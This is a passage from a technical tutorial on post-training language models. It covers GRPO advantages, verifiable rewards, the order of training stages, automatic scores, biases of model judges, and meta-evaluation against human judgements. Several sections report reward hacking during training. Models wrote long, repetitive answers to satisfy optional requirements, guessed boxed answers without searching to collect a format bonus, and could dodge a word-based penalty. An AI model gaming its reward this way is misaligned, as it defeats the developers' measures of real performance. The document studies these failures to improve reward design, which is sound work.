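| Mean subtracted only | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Compared with the average of the others | 1 | −0.33 |

The division matters when rewards are noisy. If the best of the four answers gets only 0.1 for partial credit and the others get 0, its advantage is still 1.5 with the division, but 0.075 without it. Dividing therefore gives a small and perhaps accidental difference in grading as much weight as a real success. Chang and colleagues tested this while training Rufus-Air to search the web, with rewards from a model judge. At successive checks on held-out questions, the run without the division scored between 55.8 and 64.8, and the run with it scored between 49.7 and 58.7.

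Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If the model makes two mistakes that cancel out and reaches the right result, training makes both mistakes more likely. Over many samples, training should still favor sound reasoning, which reaches the right result more often. Process reward models address this more directly by scoring each reasoning step, but they need labels for the steps.

Training programs also limit how far one batch can move the model. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) gives the limits for Mellum 2, a coding model from JetBrains, as a 20% decrease or a 28% increase in a token's probability, relative to its value when the model wrote it. If that value was 0.50, the loss stops pushing the probability up at 0.64 when the token was in a good answer, and stops pushing it down at 0.40 when the token was in a bad one.

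Like several other recent recipes, that of Kojic and colleagues has no KL penalty, so their loss does not penalize the model for moving away from the supervised checkpoint. Chang and colleagues also mostly left the penalty out, but used a small one for web search, where the model's token choices had become steadily more random without it.

### Verifiable rewards

For many tasks, a program called a verifier can check the model's answer. In the last stage of training Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues gave the model a fixed reward if the verifier accepted its answer and no reward otherwise. They named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

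For mathematics, the prompt usually requires the model to put its final answer in a marked box. The verifier extracts this answer, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the known answer, so that 1/2 and 0.5 can both count as correct. In the reasoning stage of Rufus-Air, 83.5% of prompts required a boxed answer, and half of the known answers were no more than five tokens long. For science questions, the verifier used approximate text matching, which is more likely to accept a wrong answer or reject a right one.

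For code, the Rufus-Air verifier takes the last block of Python in the answer and runs it in an isolated environment on up to 50 tests. The reward is 1 only if every test passes. Kojic and colleagues instead used the share of passed tests as the reward for some of their tasks. This gives credit for a partial solution but can reward a program that never works properly.

Chang and colleagues had a language model combine two to six requirements that a program can check into a single prompt, and write a Python function to check each one. An answer had to meet all of them to earn the reward. The functions don't measure the quality of an answer, so three paragraphs of nonsense would pass a check for three paragraphs.

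Verifiers can also check the results of actions. In one exercise, Rufus-Air had to use the tools of a simulated music service to create a playlist of an artist's most popular tracks. A program then checked the service's database to see whether the playlist was right.

In Tülu 3, the gains from this stage were narrow. The training prompts targeted three of the twelve tests, GSM8K, MATH and IFEval. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 3.3, 1.7 and 1.3 points on these, while its average score on the other nine fell slightly. The larger training sets for Olmo 3 and Mellum 2 cover more skills. The Olmo 3 set has roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat, and a model judges the answers that no program can check.

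### Prompts that always or never succeed

If the four answers in the example were all right or all wrong, every reward would equal the mean and every advantage would be zero. The prompt would then have no effect on the weights, and the time spent generating the answers would be wasted. With groups of 16, a prompt that the model solves half the time almost always produces both right and wrong answers, but one that it solves 1% or 99% of the time does so in only about 15% of groups.

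Prompts that a model always or never solves are common. When Chang and colleagues had a model attempt each of their web-search questions eight times, it never solved 15.5% of them and always solved 31.4%. They kept only the questions it had solved one to three times. An earlier filter had removed questions the model could answer without searching, and the two filters together reduced 36,614 candidates to about 2,200.

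A prompt's difficulty also changes as the model improves, so in the reasoning stage the program drew about four times as many prompts as it needed at each step. It kept those with at least one success and an average reward of at most 0.8. Problems that had been too hard entered the training as soon as the model began to solve them.

For the coding stage, the researchers dropped problems that the model solved in all four trial attempts but kept those it never solved. Four attempts are too few to tell whether the model can solve a hard problem. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has an 81% chance of failing all four attempts, but a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, the group size used in this stage.

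A model can also fail a prompt every time because the prompt's listed solution or tests are wrong. Chang and colleagues guarded against this by keeping only the reasoning and coding problems that another model, GPT-OSS-120B, had solved at least once. The filter removes many broken problems, along with sound ones that are too hard for GPT-OSS-120B. It does not remove problems whose tests are too lenient, since both GPT-OSS-120B and the model being trained can pass those with a wrong program.

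### The order of the stages

Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 both use supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Rufus-Air has no DPO stage and goes through seven rounds of reinforcement learning, each starting from the previous stage's checkpoint.

| Stage | Source of the reward | Change on one target test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Supervised fine-tuning | none | – |
| 2. Reasoning | match with known solution, puzzle checkers | GPQA, 68.2 to 73.5 |
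| 3. Coding | program tests | LiveCodeBench, 68.6 to 75.9 |
| 4. Instruction following | Python checks and a model judge | IFBench, 63.8 to 77.8 |
| 5. General tool use | check of the final database | MCP-Atlas, 35.0 to 42.8 |
| 6. Coding agent | program tests | SWE-bench Verified, 65.6 to 67.8 |
| 7. Web search | model judge with known solution | BrowseComp, 34.2 to 37.2 |
| 8. Open-ended answers | learned reward model | Arena-Hard, 83.1 to 89.1 |

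Chang and colleagues chose this order so that basic skills come before those that depend on them, and rewards that are easy to game come last. The fourth stage uses a model judge fairly early, but they argue that following instructions is close to what the model already does, which leaves little room for exploiting the judge. They saw no serious problem in that stage and were most worried about the learned reward model in the last one.

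They write that running this stage last shortens the time training spends optimising a reward that the model can game. Strictly speaking, that time depends on the number of steps in the stage, not on when the stage runs. Running it last does mean that no later stage can build on, or correct, whatever the model learns from a faulty reward.

Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 use preference pairs, the softer signal, before verifiable rewards. This order need not contradict the reasoning behind Rufus-Air, because DPO uses a fixed set of answers and the model cannot find new ones that exploit the judge. Ettinger and colleagues also found that their preference stage prepared the model for reinforcement learning. Chang and colleagues preferred to score answers the model generates during training, which can correct its current mistakes but also lets it find answers that the reward model overrates.

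Little direct evidence supports any particular order of training stages. Chang and colleagues found that the instruction-following stage helped more after the reasoning stage than straight after supervised fine-tuning. Otherwise, they claim only that their order worked, not that it was the best. No order protects what the model has already learned, because each stage changes the same weights. Rufus-Air's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 65.6 to 67.8 during the sixth stage, but the finished model scored 65.6 again. The researchers did not run the test between the last two stages, so they could not say which one caused the drop.

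Kojic and colleagues used the simplest sequence, supervised fine-tuning followed directly by RLVR. They decided against training a reward model because a program could check every answer in their training set, while errors in a reward model "could dominate the gradient signal". However, their system does include a model judge for free-form answers.

With reinforcement learning, the version of Mellum 2 that answers directly rose from 43.1 to 66.3 on a test of calling software tools and from 29.9 to 41.7 on AIME. Its win rate against an older open model, as judged by a model in JetBrains' own comparison, rose only from 66.7% to 68.1%. Its share of harmful answers on HarmBench, a safety test, rose from 8.4% to 23.1%, possibly because none of the six categories of training prompts was about safety.

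### Training on a score and selecting by it

Preference tuning and reinforcement learning use the automatic score as the training target, so errors in the score affect the model's weights. When a developer uses the score only to choose between finished candidates, its errors can lead to the wrong choice but do not change the candidates.

Suppose a lenient verifier accepts one of the wrong answers in the group of four. The table uses the version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation.

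| Answer | Advantage with a correct verifier | Advantage with the lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.5 | +0.87 |
| Wrong, but accepted | −0.5 | +0.87 |
| Wrong (two answers) | −0.5 each | −0.87 each |

When the verifier accepts a wrong answer, training reinforces it as strongly as a right one. If the verifier makes this mistake on 2% of questions, it changes a finished model's score by at most two points, and the errors partly cancel when two candidates make the same mistakes. During training, however, the model can learn whatever feature got the wrong answer accepted and use it on other questions. Random errors do less harm because they tend to average out over many answers. The 500 training steps for the version of Mellum 2 that answers directly used about two million scored answers, which is enough to average out a lot of noise but also enough to teach the model any consistent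 flaw in the reward.

Rejecting right answers has milder effects than accepting wrong ones. If the verifier rejects the only right answer in a group of four, all four rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. If it rejects one right answer but accepts another written in a different form, the model learns to prefer the accepted form.

Chang and colleagues twice removed a flawed reward after seeing how it changed the model's behaviour. In the instruction-following stage, they tried adding optional requirements to the required ones, about ten per prompt, and the model began to write long, repetitive answers that touched on as many of them as possible. In the web-search stage, they gave a small bonus for putting an answer in the box, and the model learned to get it by guessing without searching.

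Training can produce unwanted behavior that the reward does not measure. The version of Mellum 2 that answers directly was supposed to be brief, but in an early run it started reasoning at length inside its answers, often using words such as "wait" to reconsider, because the mathematics verifier checked only the result. Kojic and colleagues then reduced the reward for correct answers that contained such words. Near the end of training, mathematics answers contained an average of 7.3 such words in a run without this penalty and 0.6 in the run with it. The penalty is also an automatic score, and a model could in principle avoid it by reasoning at length without those words.

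An error in a training reward also takes more work to repair than an error in a selection score. Developers can correct a selection score and rescore the saved candidates. To repair the effects of a faulty reward, they have to return to a checkpoint from before that training stage and repeat everything since.

Once a model has been trained on a score, a rise in that score mainly shows that the training worked, so the developer needs a different measure to find out whether the model has improved. Chang and colleagues tested Rufus-Air's web search with a search engine it had not used in training and a stronger judge than the one that gave the rewards. Rufus-Air's 3.0-point gain on BrowseComp under those conditions is better evidence of improvement than the larger rise in its training reward.

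## Choosing automatic scores: how each is computed and what it misses

Automatic scores range from the loss, which the training program already computes, to a strong language model's judgments of every answer. Each score detects some mistakes and misses others, so the developer has to choose one that suits the task.

### Validation loss

To compute the validation loss, the developer holds some example conversations out of the training data and averages the model's −ln p over the tokens of their answers. The three-token answer about the capital of France had a total loss of 1.022, or 0.341 per token. Some developers instead report the perplexity, here e^0.341 or 1.41, which ranks candidates in the same order. The model only assigns probabilities to the reference answers and generates no text, so the score takes very little compute and has no sampling noise.

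If the validation loss rises while the training loss still falls, the model is probably overfitting. But the validation loss is an average that weights all tokens equally. Suppose a model's probability for the correct number in a 100-token answer drops from 0.9 to 0.1. That adds (ln 9)/100 = 0.022 to the average loss. If the probability of each of the other 99 tokens rises by 2.3%, for instance from 0.800 to 0.818, the loss ends up slightly lower, although the model will now usually get the number wrong.

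The loss also doesn't measure how well the model writes on its own, because at each token the program supplies the reference's earlier words, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. Comparing data mixtures by loss is risky because a candidate trained on answers styled like the held-out ones has an advantage.

### Text overlap

ROUGE-L measures how much wording a model's answer shares with a reference answer. A program finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If this series has L words, the model's answer has m words and the reference has n words, the usual score is 2L / (m + n).

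Suppose a user asks which day a meeting is on, and the nine-word reference answer is "The board moved the meeting from Monday to Thursday".

| Answer | Words | Shared series | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The board moved the meeting from Monday to Tuesday" (wrong) | 9 | 8 | 16/18 = 0.89 |
| "It is now on Thursday instead" (right) | 6 | 1 | 2/15 = 0.13 |

The wrong answer scores more than six times as high as the right one. If the reference were just "Thursday", the answer "Thursday" would score 1 and "Tuesday" would score 0, so ROUGE-L can work well when answers are short and fixed. It fails on tasks such as writing a title, where, as Doostmohammadi and colleagues point out, no set of references can cover all the good answers.

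BERTScore compares meanings instead of exact words. A small language model turns every word of both texts into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. The program matches each word with the most similar one in the other text and averages the similarities. "Rescheduled" can match "moved", so BERTScore gives paraphrases more credit than ROUGE-L does. But "Tuesday" and "Thursday" occur in similar contexts and probably have similar numbers, so the wrong answer in the example would still score well.

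### Exact match, extraction and tests

When a task has one correct result, a program can check it, but must first find it in the model's answer. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert and colleagues found that models often ignored the required format for mathematical answers even after seeing examples of it. Their program therefore looked for the result in the standard sentence, in the last pair of square brackets, and between the last two dollar signs, which mark formulas. Compared with checking the standard sentence alone, this sometimes raised MATH scores by up to 10 points, whereas preference tuning lowered the largest Tülu 3 model's score by only 3.5 points. If one candidate follows the format and another doesn't, the extraction rule can easily determine which scores higher.

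With a strict rule for extracting answers, the score depends on both mathematical ability and following the required format. A lenient rule may pick up a number that isn't the model's final answer. Reporting both scores shows how much of a difference between models is due to format.

Scoring rules matter even more when the answer is part of a conversation. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) applied three rules to the same 2,250 mathematics-tutoring dialogues to judge whether the tutoring succeeded. Strict text matching gave success rates of 40–44%. Using a program to extract numbers and allowing a small tolerance gave 44–47%. Using GPT-5-mini as a judge that accepted paraphrases and evidence of sound reasoning gave 78–84%. A dialogue in which the student explains the idea correctly but never states the number can pass with the GPT-5-mini judge but fail strict matching.

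IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as writing at least 400 words or using no commas. Its strict version checks the answer as written. The loose version also accepts an answer that passes after small changes, such as removing the first line, which may only be an introduction like "Sure, here it is". Developers can measure either the share of individual instructions that a model follows or the share of prompts for which it follows every instruction. An answer that meets two of three requirements counts as two instructions followed out of three in the first score and as a failure in the second.

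The loose and strict rules can lead a developer to choose different models. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs of answers ranked by a reward model. After training, the share of prompts for which the model followed every instruction rose from 75.0% to 75.8% under the loose rule but fell from 72.5% to 68.0% under the strict one.

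Developers usually check code by running unit tests, and they must choose how many attempts to allow. The pass@1 score is the chance that a single program passes, while pass@10, which Lambert and colleagues used for programming, counts a problem as solved if any of ten attempts passes. The choice can change which candidate ranks higher. If one candidate always solves half the problems and never the others, and another has an independent 20% chance on each attempt at every problem, the first leads on pass@1 by 50% to 20%, but the second leads on pass@10 by about 89% to 50%.

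| Candidate | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Always solves half the problems | 50% | 50% |
| Solves each problem 20% of the time | 20% | 89% |

The candidate with the lower pass@10 is much better for a user who will run the first program they get. Unit tests also miss qualities that nobody wrote a test for, typically readability and security.

### Reward-model scores

A developer can also use a reward model to score each candidate's answers to a fixed set of prompts. This takes less compute than using a model judge of the same size, because the reward model outputs one number instead of generating text. Reward-model scoring is also one of the few methods that work for open-ended answers without a reference.

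The developer still has to combine the scores across prompts, and the choice of method can change the winner. The rewards below are invented.

| Prompt | Candidate A | Candidate B | Predicted chance that people prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 62% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 62% |
| 3 | −6.0 | −1.0 | 1% |
| Average | −0.33 | 1.00 | 42% |

Candidate A wins on two of the three prompts, but B has the higher average reward because A did much worse on the third. The last column uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn each difference in reward into a chance of winning, which limits the influence of any one prompt. It also favours B, but less strongly than the average rewards do.

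A reward model reflects the preferences in its training data, which may give little weight to exact requirements. In the IFEval example, Viswanathan and colleagues used a reward model that ranked fourth on RewardBench, a leading test of reward models, yet training on its choices made the language model worse at following instructions exactly. Candidates trained using one reward model also need to be scored by a different one.

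### How model judges grade and compare

A model judge gets a prompt with the user's request, one or more answers and some criteria. A program then reads the verdict from the judge's reply, so the score again depends on extraction. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The judges followed the requested verdict format 76.9% of the time, and a more flexible program could read 90.5% of the verdicts. For the weakest judge, Phi-4-mini, that program could read only 62.7%.

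Grading one answer at a time takes only one judgement per prompt for each new candidate, and the developer can compare the grades with earlier ones. But the grades can be erratic. *Robust Checkpoint Selection for Multimodal LLMs via Multi-Stage Evaluation and Stability-Aware Ranking* (Xu, Li and Salas, 2026) gives the example of a question about a photographed receipt. Different correct phrasings of "$15.12" received different scores, and wrong answers often received 0.40 to 0.55.

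They also compared several similar checkpoints on repeated samples of 500 to 800 questions and measured how consistently the same checkpoint came first. The consistency was 0.38 when the judge graded each answer separately and 0.82 when it ranked several answers together. It was 0.89 for direct comparisons of pairs, but these covered only the finalists. High consistency doesn't show that a judge is accurate, since one that always chose the longest answer would also be very consistent.

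A reference answer in the prompt gives the judge something to check against. When Doostmohammadi and colleagues left the references out, GPT-4 scored answers too high. Even with references, it could score free-form answers too low when they were good but different from the reference, and score answers too high when the task was to reword a sentence. For example, when the task was to paraphrase a question with as many changes as possible, GPT-4 often gave full marks for correctness to answers with only a minor change, such as "bring" to "take". References therefore help most where there is little room for variation, which is also where cheaper scores work best.

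### Win rates in AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2

The two best-known judge benchmarks compare each candidate with a fixed opponent. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 fairly simple instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo is both the opponent and the judge. For each instruction, the program shows the judge the two answers in random order and records the probability that it would choose the candidate's. The win rate is the average of these probabilities over all instructions, so a probability of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a win.

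According to the AlpacaEval project page, a run costs less than $10 and takes less than three minutes. Having one person judge the same 805 pairs would cost about $240 and take about eight hours, at the rates the project paid its human annotators.

Arena-Hard uses more difficult prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. A program grouped the prompts into about 4,000 topics, and GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for domain knowledge. The final 500 prompts came from topics that scored well, such as game development and mathematical proofs. Topics such as "Flirty Texting Strategies" scored poorly, so a win rate on these 500 prompts is a poor measure of how well a model handles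 casual conversation. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes version 2, which again has 500 hard prompts and adds 250 for creative writing.

In Li and colleagues' procedure, the judge first writes its own answer, then reads the two answers being compared and gives one of five verdicts, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". A heavy defeat lowers a candidate's score more than a narrow one. The judge sees every pair in both orders, which makes 1,000 judgements per candidate and costs about $20. A Bradley-Terry model turns the verdicts into a win rate. To estimate the margin of error, the program repeatedly resamples the judgements at random and recalculates the win rate.

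The two parts of version 2 can rank models differently. Chang and colleagues reported that Rufus-Air beat GLM-4.5-Air 89.1 to 55.0 on the hard prompts but lost 53.0 to 60.3 on creative writing. Averaging over all 750 prompts would give 77.1 to 56.8 and hide Rufus-Air's weakness in creative writing.

The choice of opponent also affects how well a win rate separates candidates. Suppose the Bradley-Terry scores of two candidates differ by 0.4. They win 50% and 60% of comparisons against an opponent as strong as the weaker candidate, but only 4.7% and 6.9% against an opponent whose score is 3 above the weaker candidate's. With 500 prompts, the ten-point gap is about 3.2 standard errors and the two-point gap only about 1.5. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), which tested each of 22 models as the opponent, argues for one of middling strength.

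Rules for ties differ too. *SP^2DPO* (2026) counts a tie on Arena-Hard as half a win, while a simpler judge in *JudgeBench* (2024) has to pick a winner. Mikhailov and colleagues' human annotators called 13.8% of pairs a tie on overall quality and 72.4% on truthfulness. The judges called ties far less often, even though their instructions allowed them. When two answers are equally good, a judge forced to choose has to rely on something other than quality, such as the answers' order or length.

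### Biases of model judges

Mikhailov and colleagues showed the judges each pair of answers in both orders. On average, the judges chose whichever answer came first both times in 15.0% of decisions, and whichever came second both times in 4.2%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, chose the first answer both times in 45.7% of decisions and Gemini-2.5-Pro in only 2.2%, while GPT-5 slightly favoured the second.

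The usual correction is to have the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders and average the verdicts. If the judge chooses the first answer each time, the verdicts cancel out and the pair counts as a tie. This removes the bias, but nearly half of Qwen2.5-7B's comparisons would contribute nothing. Randomizing the order, as AlpacaEval does, needs half as many judgements but leaves the position errors in the result as noise.

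Longer answers also have an advantage. The judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, and people chose it in 60.2% of the same ones. For overall quality, the judges chose the longer answer about as often as people did when the lengths differed by less than a quarter, but 9.1 percentage points more often when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that length swayed judges of answers about images even more than position did.

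Judges may also favour text like their own. This bias is hard to measure because a judge's own answer may be better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) notes. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes earlier work that avoided this problem by using tasks whose answers a program can verify. Mikhailov and colleagues instead compared each judge with people and with unrelated judges on the same pairs of answers. In nine of twelve combinations of a judge and a related model, the judge favoured that model by 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points. The pattern was irregular, with GPT-4o-mini favouring its own answers by 10.0 points but marking GPT-4's down by 7.0.

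According to AlpacaEval's project page, a judge may favour candidates fine-tuned on answers from the judge's own model. This matters for instruction tuning because models write much of the training data. A data mixture with many answers from the judge's family could therefore win because its style resembles the judge's. Using a judge from another family reduces this risk.

A judge's preference for its own answers may not change the order of clearly different models. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) ranked five models with three different judges and got the same order each time. Mistral Large's win rate was 32.7% when GPT-4 was the judge and 45.5% when it judged itself. Not all of this difference is self-preference, since Mistral Large also gave the other models it compared with GPT-4 win rates 4 to 10 points higher than GPT-4 gave them. But even a few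 points of self-preference could decide the choice between two similar candidates.

For a developer, the judge model's most serious bias is probably its preference for style over substance. In an experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues, GPT-4o compared two models and overwhelmingly preferred the one that was less than a third as accurate in mathematics. Where a program can check the answer, the developer should use it instead. Elsewhere, the developer can set priorities in the judge's instructions. For questions about images, Xu and colleagues instructed the judge to put support from the visible evidence ahead of style.

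Training models specially for judging does not remove the familiar biases, according to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026). A panel of judges helps only if its members make different mistakes. Mikhailov and colleagues found that their five best judges agreed with one another more than with people, and that the panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than the best single judge.

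Asking the judge to explain its verdicts slightly improved average accuracy when it assessed all criteria at once, but reduced it when each criterion had its own prompt. The explanations were poor evidence that a verdict was right, because explanations of wrong verdicts were coherent too. When the judge disagreed with the human verdict, readers who saw only its explanation could identify the judge's choice 87% of the time and the human one 2% of the time.

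### The length-controlled win rate

Dubois and colleagues corrected AlpacaEval for length by estimating how the judge would have voted if both answers had been equally long. They modelled the chance that the judge prefers candidate m to opponent b on instruction x as

P = σ( θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh[(length_m − length_b) / s] + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

The θ terms stand for the general quality of the two models, γ_x for the difficulty of the instruction, and the ψ terms for how much that difficulty affects each model. In the length term, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ measures how strongly the judge's verdict on this candidate depends on length. The tanh function flattens, so an answer ten times as long gets little more credit than one three times as long.

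A program first estimates each instruction's difficulty from the results of all models on the leaderboard. It then fits the other numbers to the 805 verdicts on the new candidate. To get the corrected win rate, it sets the length term to zero, recalculates P for each instruction and averages the results.

Suppose a candidate's general quality is 0.40 below the opponent's, φ is 0.80, and the candidate's answer to one instruction is longer by one standard deviation. For simplicity, the instruction term is zero.

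| | Actual lengths | Equal lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Length, 0.80 × tanh(1) | +0.61 | 0 |
| Sum | +0.21 | −0.40 |
| Chance of winning, σ(sum) | 55% | 40% |

The candidate appears to win this comparison only because it wrote more. Correcting for length can change real scores just as much. GPT-4's June 2023 version wrote 1,140 characters on average, against the opponent's 2,049, and the correction raised its win rate from 15.8% to 30.2%. A preference-tuned version of Mistral, a much smaller model, averaged 2,521 characters, and the correction lowered its win rate from 33.2% to 29.7%. The smaller model went from leading GPT-4 by 17 points to trailing it by half a point.

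The correction also made the score harder to change by prompting. Dubois and colleagues told the opponent model to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, then compared these answers with its normal ones. The raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while the corrected rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. For GPT-4's June version, the corrected rate still varied with the prompt, from 21.6% to 33.8%.

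The formula treats padding and useful detail the same way, so if a candidate's longer answers win because they contain more of what the user needs, the correction also removes some of that advantage. People also tend to choose longer answers, so a score with no length effect is not quite an estimate of human preference. A developer who sees the two win rates disagree should read some of the longer answers before choosing either.

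The same method works for other features, such as the use of lists. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding terms for them to the regression. Arena-Hard v2 offers style control, and *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reports results with and without it.

### Checklists and rubrics

A developer who instructs a judge model only to pick the better answer leaves the criteria up to the model. With a rubric, the developer lists the criteria in advance. A checklist is more specific and breaks a single request into yes-or-no questions.

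Viswanathan and colleagues generated such checklists automatically:

1. Several models of different sizes answer the request.
2. A larger model looks for ways in which the answers could fail, turns them into questions, and gives each question a weight from 0 to 100.
3. For each question, a judge scores a new answer from 0 to 100. It does so 25 times, and a program takes the average.
4. If code can check the requirement exactly, a program also gives 0 or 100, and the item's score is the average of the two.
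5. The final score is the weighted average over all the questions.

One example is a request for Airbnbs in Singapore for two people at under 5,000 pesos a night. The checklist asks whether the answer lists Airbnbs in Singapore (weight 100), whether each one takes two people (100), and whether the answer gives useful tips if live listings are unavailable (75). One answer, which offered hypothetical listings, scored 100.0, 47.9 and 85.2 on these questions. Its total was the weighted average, (100 × 100.0 + 100 × 47.9 + 75 × 85.2) / 275 = 77.0. Another answer, which objected to prices in pesos, got a total of 16.5.

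None of the three questions mentions the price limit, so an answer full of places at 20,000 pesos could get full marks. A checklist makes the judge's task clearer, but you can't tell from the score that a requirement is missing from the list. People who read 50 of these automatic checklists rated their comprehensiveness at 82%, so such gaps are fairly common.

Some indirect evidence suggests that checklists improve a judge's scores. Viswanathan and colleagues used the same 72-billion-parameter judge with and without checklists to rank pairs of answers for preference tuning. Training on the checklist rankings raised the average IFEval score from 77.3 to 78.6, while training on the plain rankings lowered it to 75.2. On InFoBench, the score rose from 78.1 to 84.1 with the checklist rankings and fell to 76.1 with the plain ones. InFoBench also grades answers requirement by requirement, which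 may explain part of the gain. On AlpacaEval, a model trained with an ordinary reward model did much better than the one trained on checklist rankings.

Checklists require many judgements, since three questions with 25 scores each need 75 for a single answer. In Mikhailov and colleagues' tests, using a separate prompt for each of five broad criteria, such as relevance and naturalness, made almost no difference on average, and it reduced accuracy when the judge also had to give an explanation. The benefit of a checklist probably comes more from its specific questions than from separate prompts.

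### Matching scores to tasks

| Task | Usable score | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual answers and labels | Exact match, or ROUGE-L with a short reference | Correct answers in an unexpected form |
| Mathematics with a single result | Verifier, with strict and flexible extraction | Faulty reasoning that reaches the right result |
| Code | Unit tests, with pass@1 if users will run the first program | Readability, security, untested cases |
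| Format and length requirements | IFEval-style checks | Whether the content is any good |
| Summaries and translations | Model judge with a reference, or BERTScore as a cheap first filter | Good versions unlike the reference; small factual errors |
| Requests with many requirements | Checklist, with programs for the exact ones | Requirements missing from the list |
| Open-ended advice and writing | Pairwise judge from another model family, both orders, raw and length-controlled win rates | Confident factual errors; tastes that judges don't share with people |
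| Large sets of open-ended answers on a small budget | Reward model not used in training, on fixed prompts | Qualities absent from its training data |
| Monitoring a training run | Validation loss on fixed examples | The quality of the answers the model writes |

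## Testing whether a score tracks human preference

A developer can test an automatic score by comparing it with human judgements of the same answers, which researchers call a meta-evaluation. The test requires the human labels that the score was meant to replace, but only for a sample, and the developer can then use the score on many more candidates. Huidrom and Belz (2025) point out that model judges often correlate strongly with people but sometimes don't, for unclear reasons, so a developer can't rely on published results to know whether a judge is reliable on a new task and has to test it there.

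### Running a meta-evaluation

1. Several candidates answer the same prompts, which should resemble what users ask.
2. At least two people judge each answer, or each pair of answers, without knowing which model wrote it.
3. The developer measures how often these people agree and combines their judgements, for instance by majority vote.
4. A program computes the automatic score for the same answers.
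5. The developer measures how well the score agrees with the combined human judgement, both for individual answers and for each model's average.

How often people agree with one another indicates how closely a score can be expected to match their preferences. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A score that matched a single labeller's choices in 70% of comparisons would therefore do almost as well as a second labeller, even though the other 30% might look like errors.

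A score can agree poorly with people on single answers and still rank models much as people do, because random errors average out over hundreds of prompts. A developer who uses the score to pick training examples or as a reward needs it to be right about individual answers, while one choosing between finished candidates only needs the averages to be right.

Researchers can also pool individual answers in several ways. They can compare every answer with every other, or compare only answers to the same prompt. Comparing answers to different prompts gives a score credit for reflecting which question was easier, which doesn't help anyone choose a model.

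### Rank correlation and pairwise accuracy

A rank correlation measures whether two sets of scores put things in the same order. It runs from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). Spearman's version replaces each score by its rank and computes the ordinary correlation of the ranks. Kendall's version looks at every pair of answers:

τ = (C − D) / √[(C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_s)]

C is the number of pairs that are in the same order in the human and score rankings, and D is the number in opposite orders. T_h counts pairs tied only in the human ranking, and T_s counts pairs tied only in the score ranking. The formula leaves out pairs tied in both, so a score gets no credit for matching a human tie.

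Pairwise accuracy gives that credit. It is the share of all pairs that the score either puts in the right order or correctly calls a tie. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, show the difference with six items, here treated as answers:

| Answer | People | Score 1 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 2 | 4 |
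| F | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The six answers form 15 pairs.

| | Score 1 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same order | 8 | 9 |
| Opposite order | 1 | 0 |
| Tied by people only | 0 | 6 |
| Tied by both | 6 | 0 |
| Kendall's τ | 7/√(9 × 9) = 0.78 | 9/√(15 × 9) = 0.77 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 14/15 = 0.93 | 9/15 = 0.60 |

Score 1 makes one mistake, and Score 2 invents six differences that people did not see. Kendall's τ rates them almost the same.

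A score with many decimal places rarely produces an exact tie, which would put it at a disadvantage. Deutsch and colleagues therefore treat any difference below a threshold as a tie, and choose the threshold that makes the score agree best with human judgments. They call this tie calibration.

Rank correlations are also undefined when all the answers in a group have the same score, because the formula divides by zero. Researchers usually drop these groups from the average. When Deutsch and colleagues rounded a translation score to a few values, its average correlation with human ratings rose considerably, because the answers in many of the difficult groups now all tied and those groups were dropped.

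Interpreting pairwise accuracy requires knowing how many pairs people judged to be ties. If they judged half the pairs to be ties, a score that gives every answer the same number is right on half the pairs.

### ROUGE-L, BERTScore and GPT-4 on twenty tasks

Doostmohammadi and colleagues used pairwise accuracy to test three kinds of score on instruction-tuned models. Their base models were Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 with 13 billion, and GPT-SW3, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained mostly on English and Nordic languages. They fine-tuned three versions of each, one on English examples, one on Swedish and one on a mix of both. They tested the single-language versions in their own language and the mixed ones in both, which made 12 configurations. Each configuration answered 300 prompts, 15 from each of 20 tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions.

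Three bilingual annotators, who could see the reference answers, rated the correctness of each answer from 1 to 3. Kendall's τ between pairs of annotators averaged 0.74, and at least two annotators gave the same rating to 93.5% of the answers. The researchers used the majority rating as the standard, or 2 when all three ratings differed.

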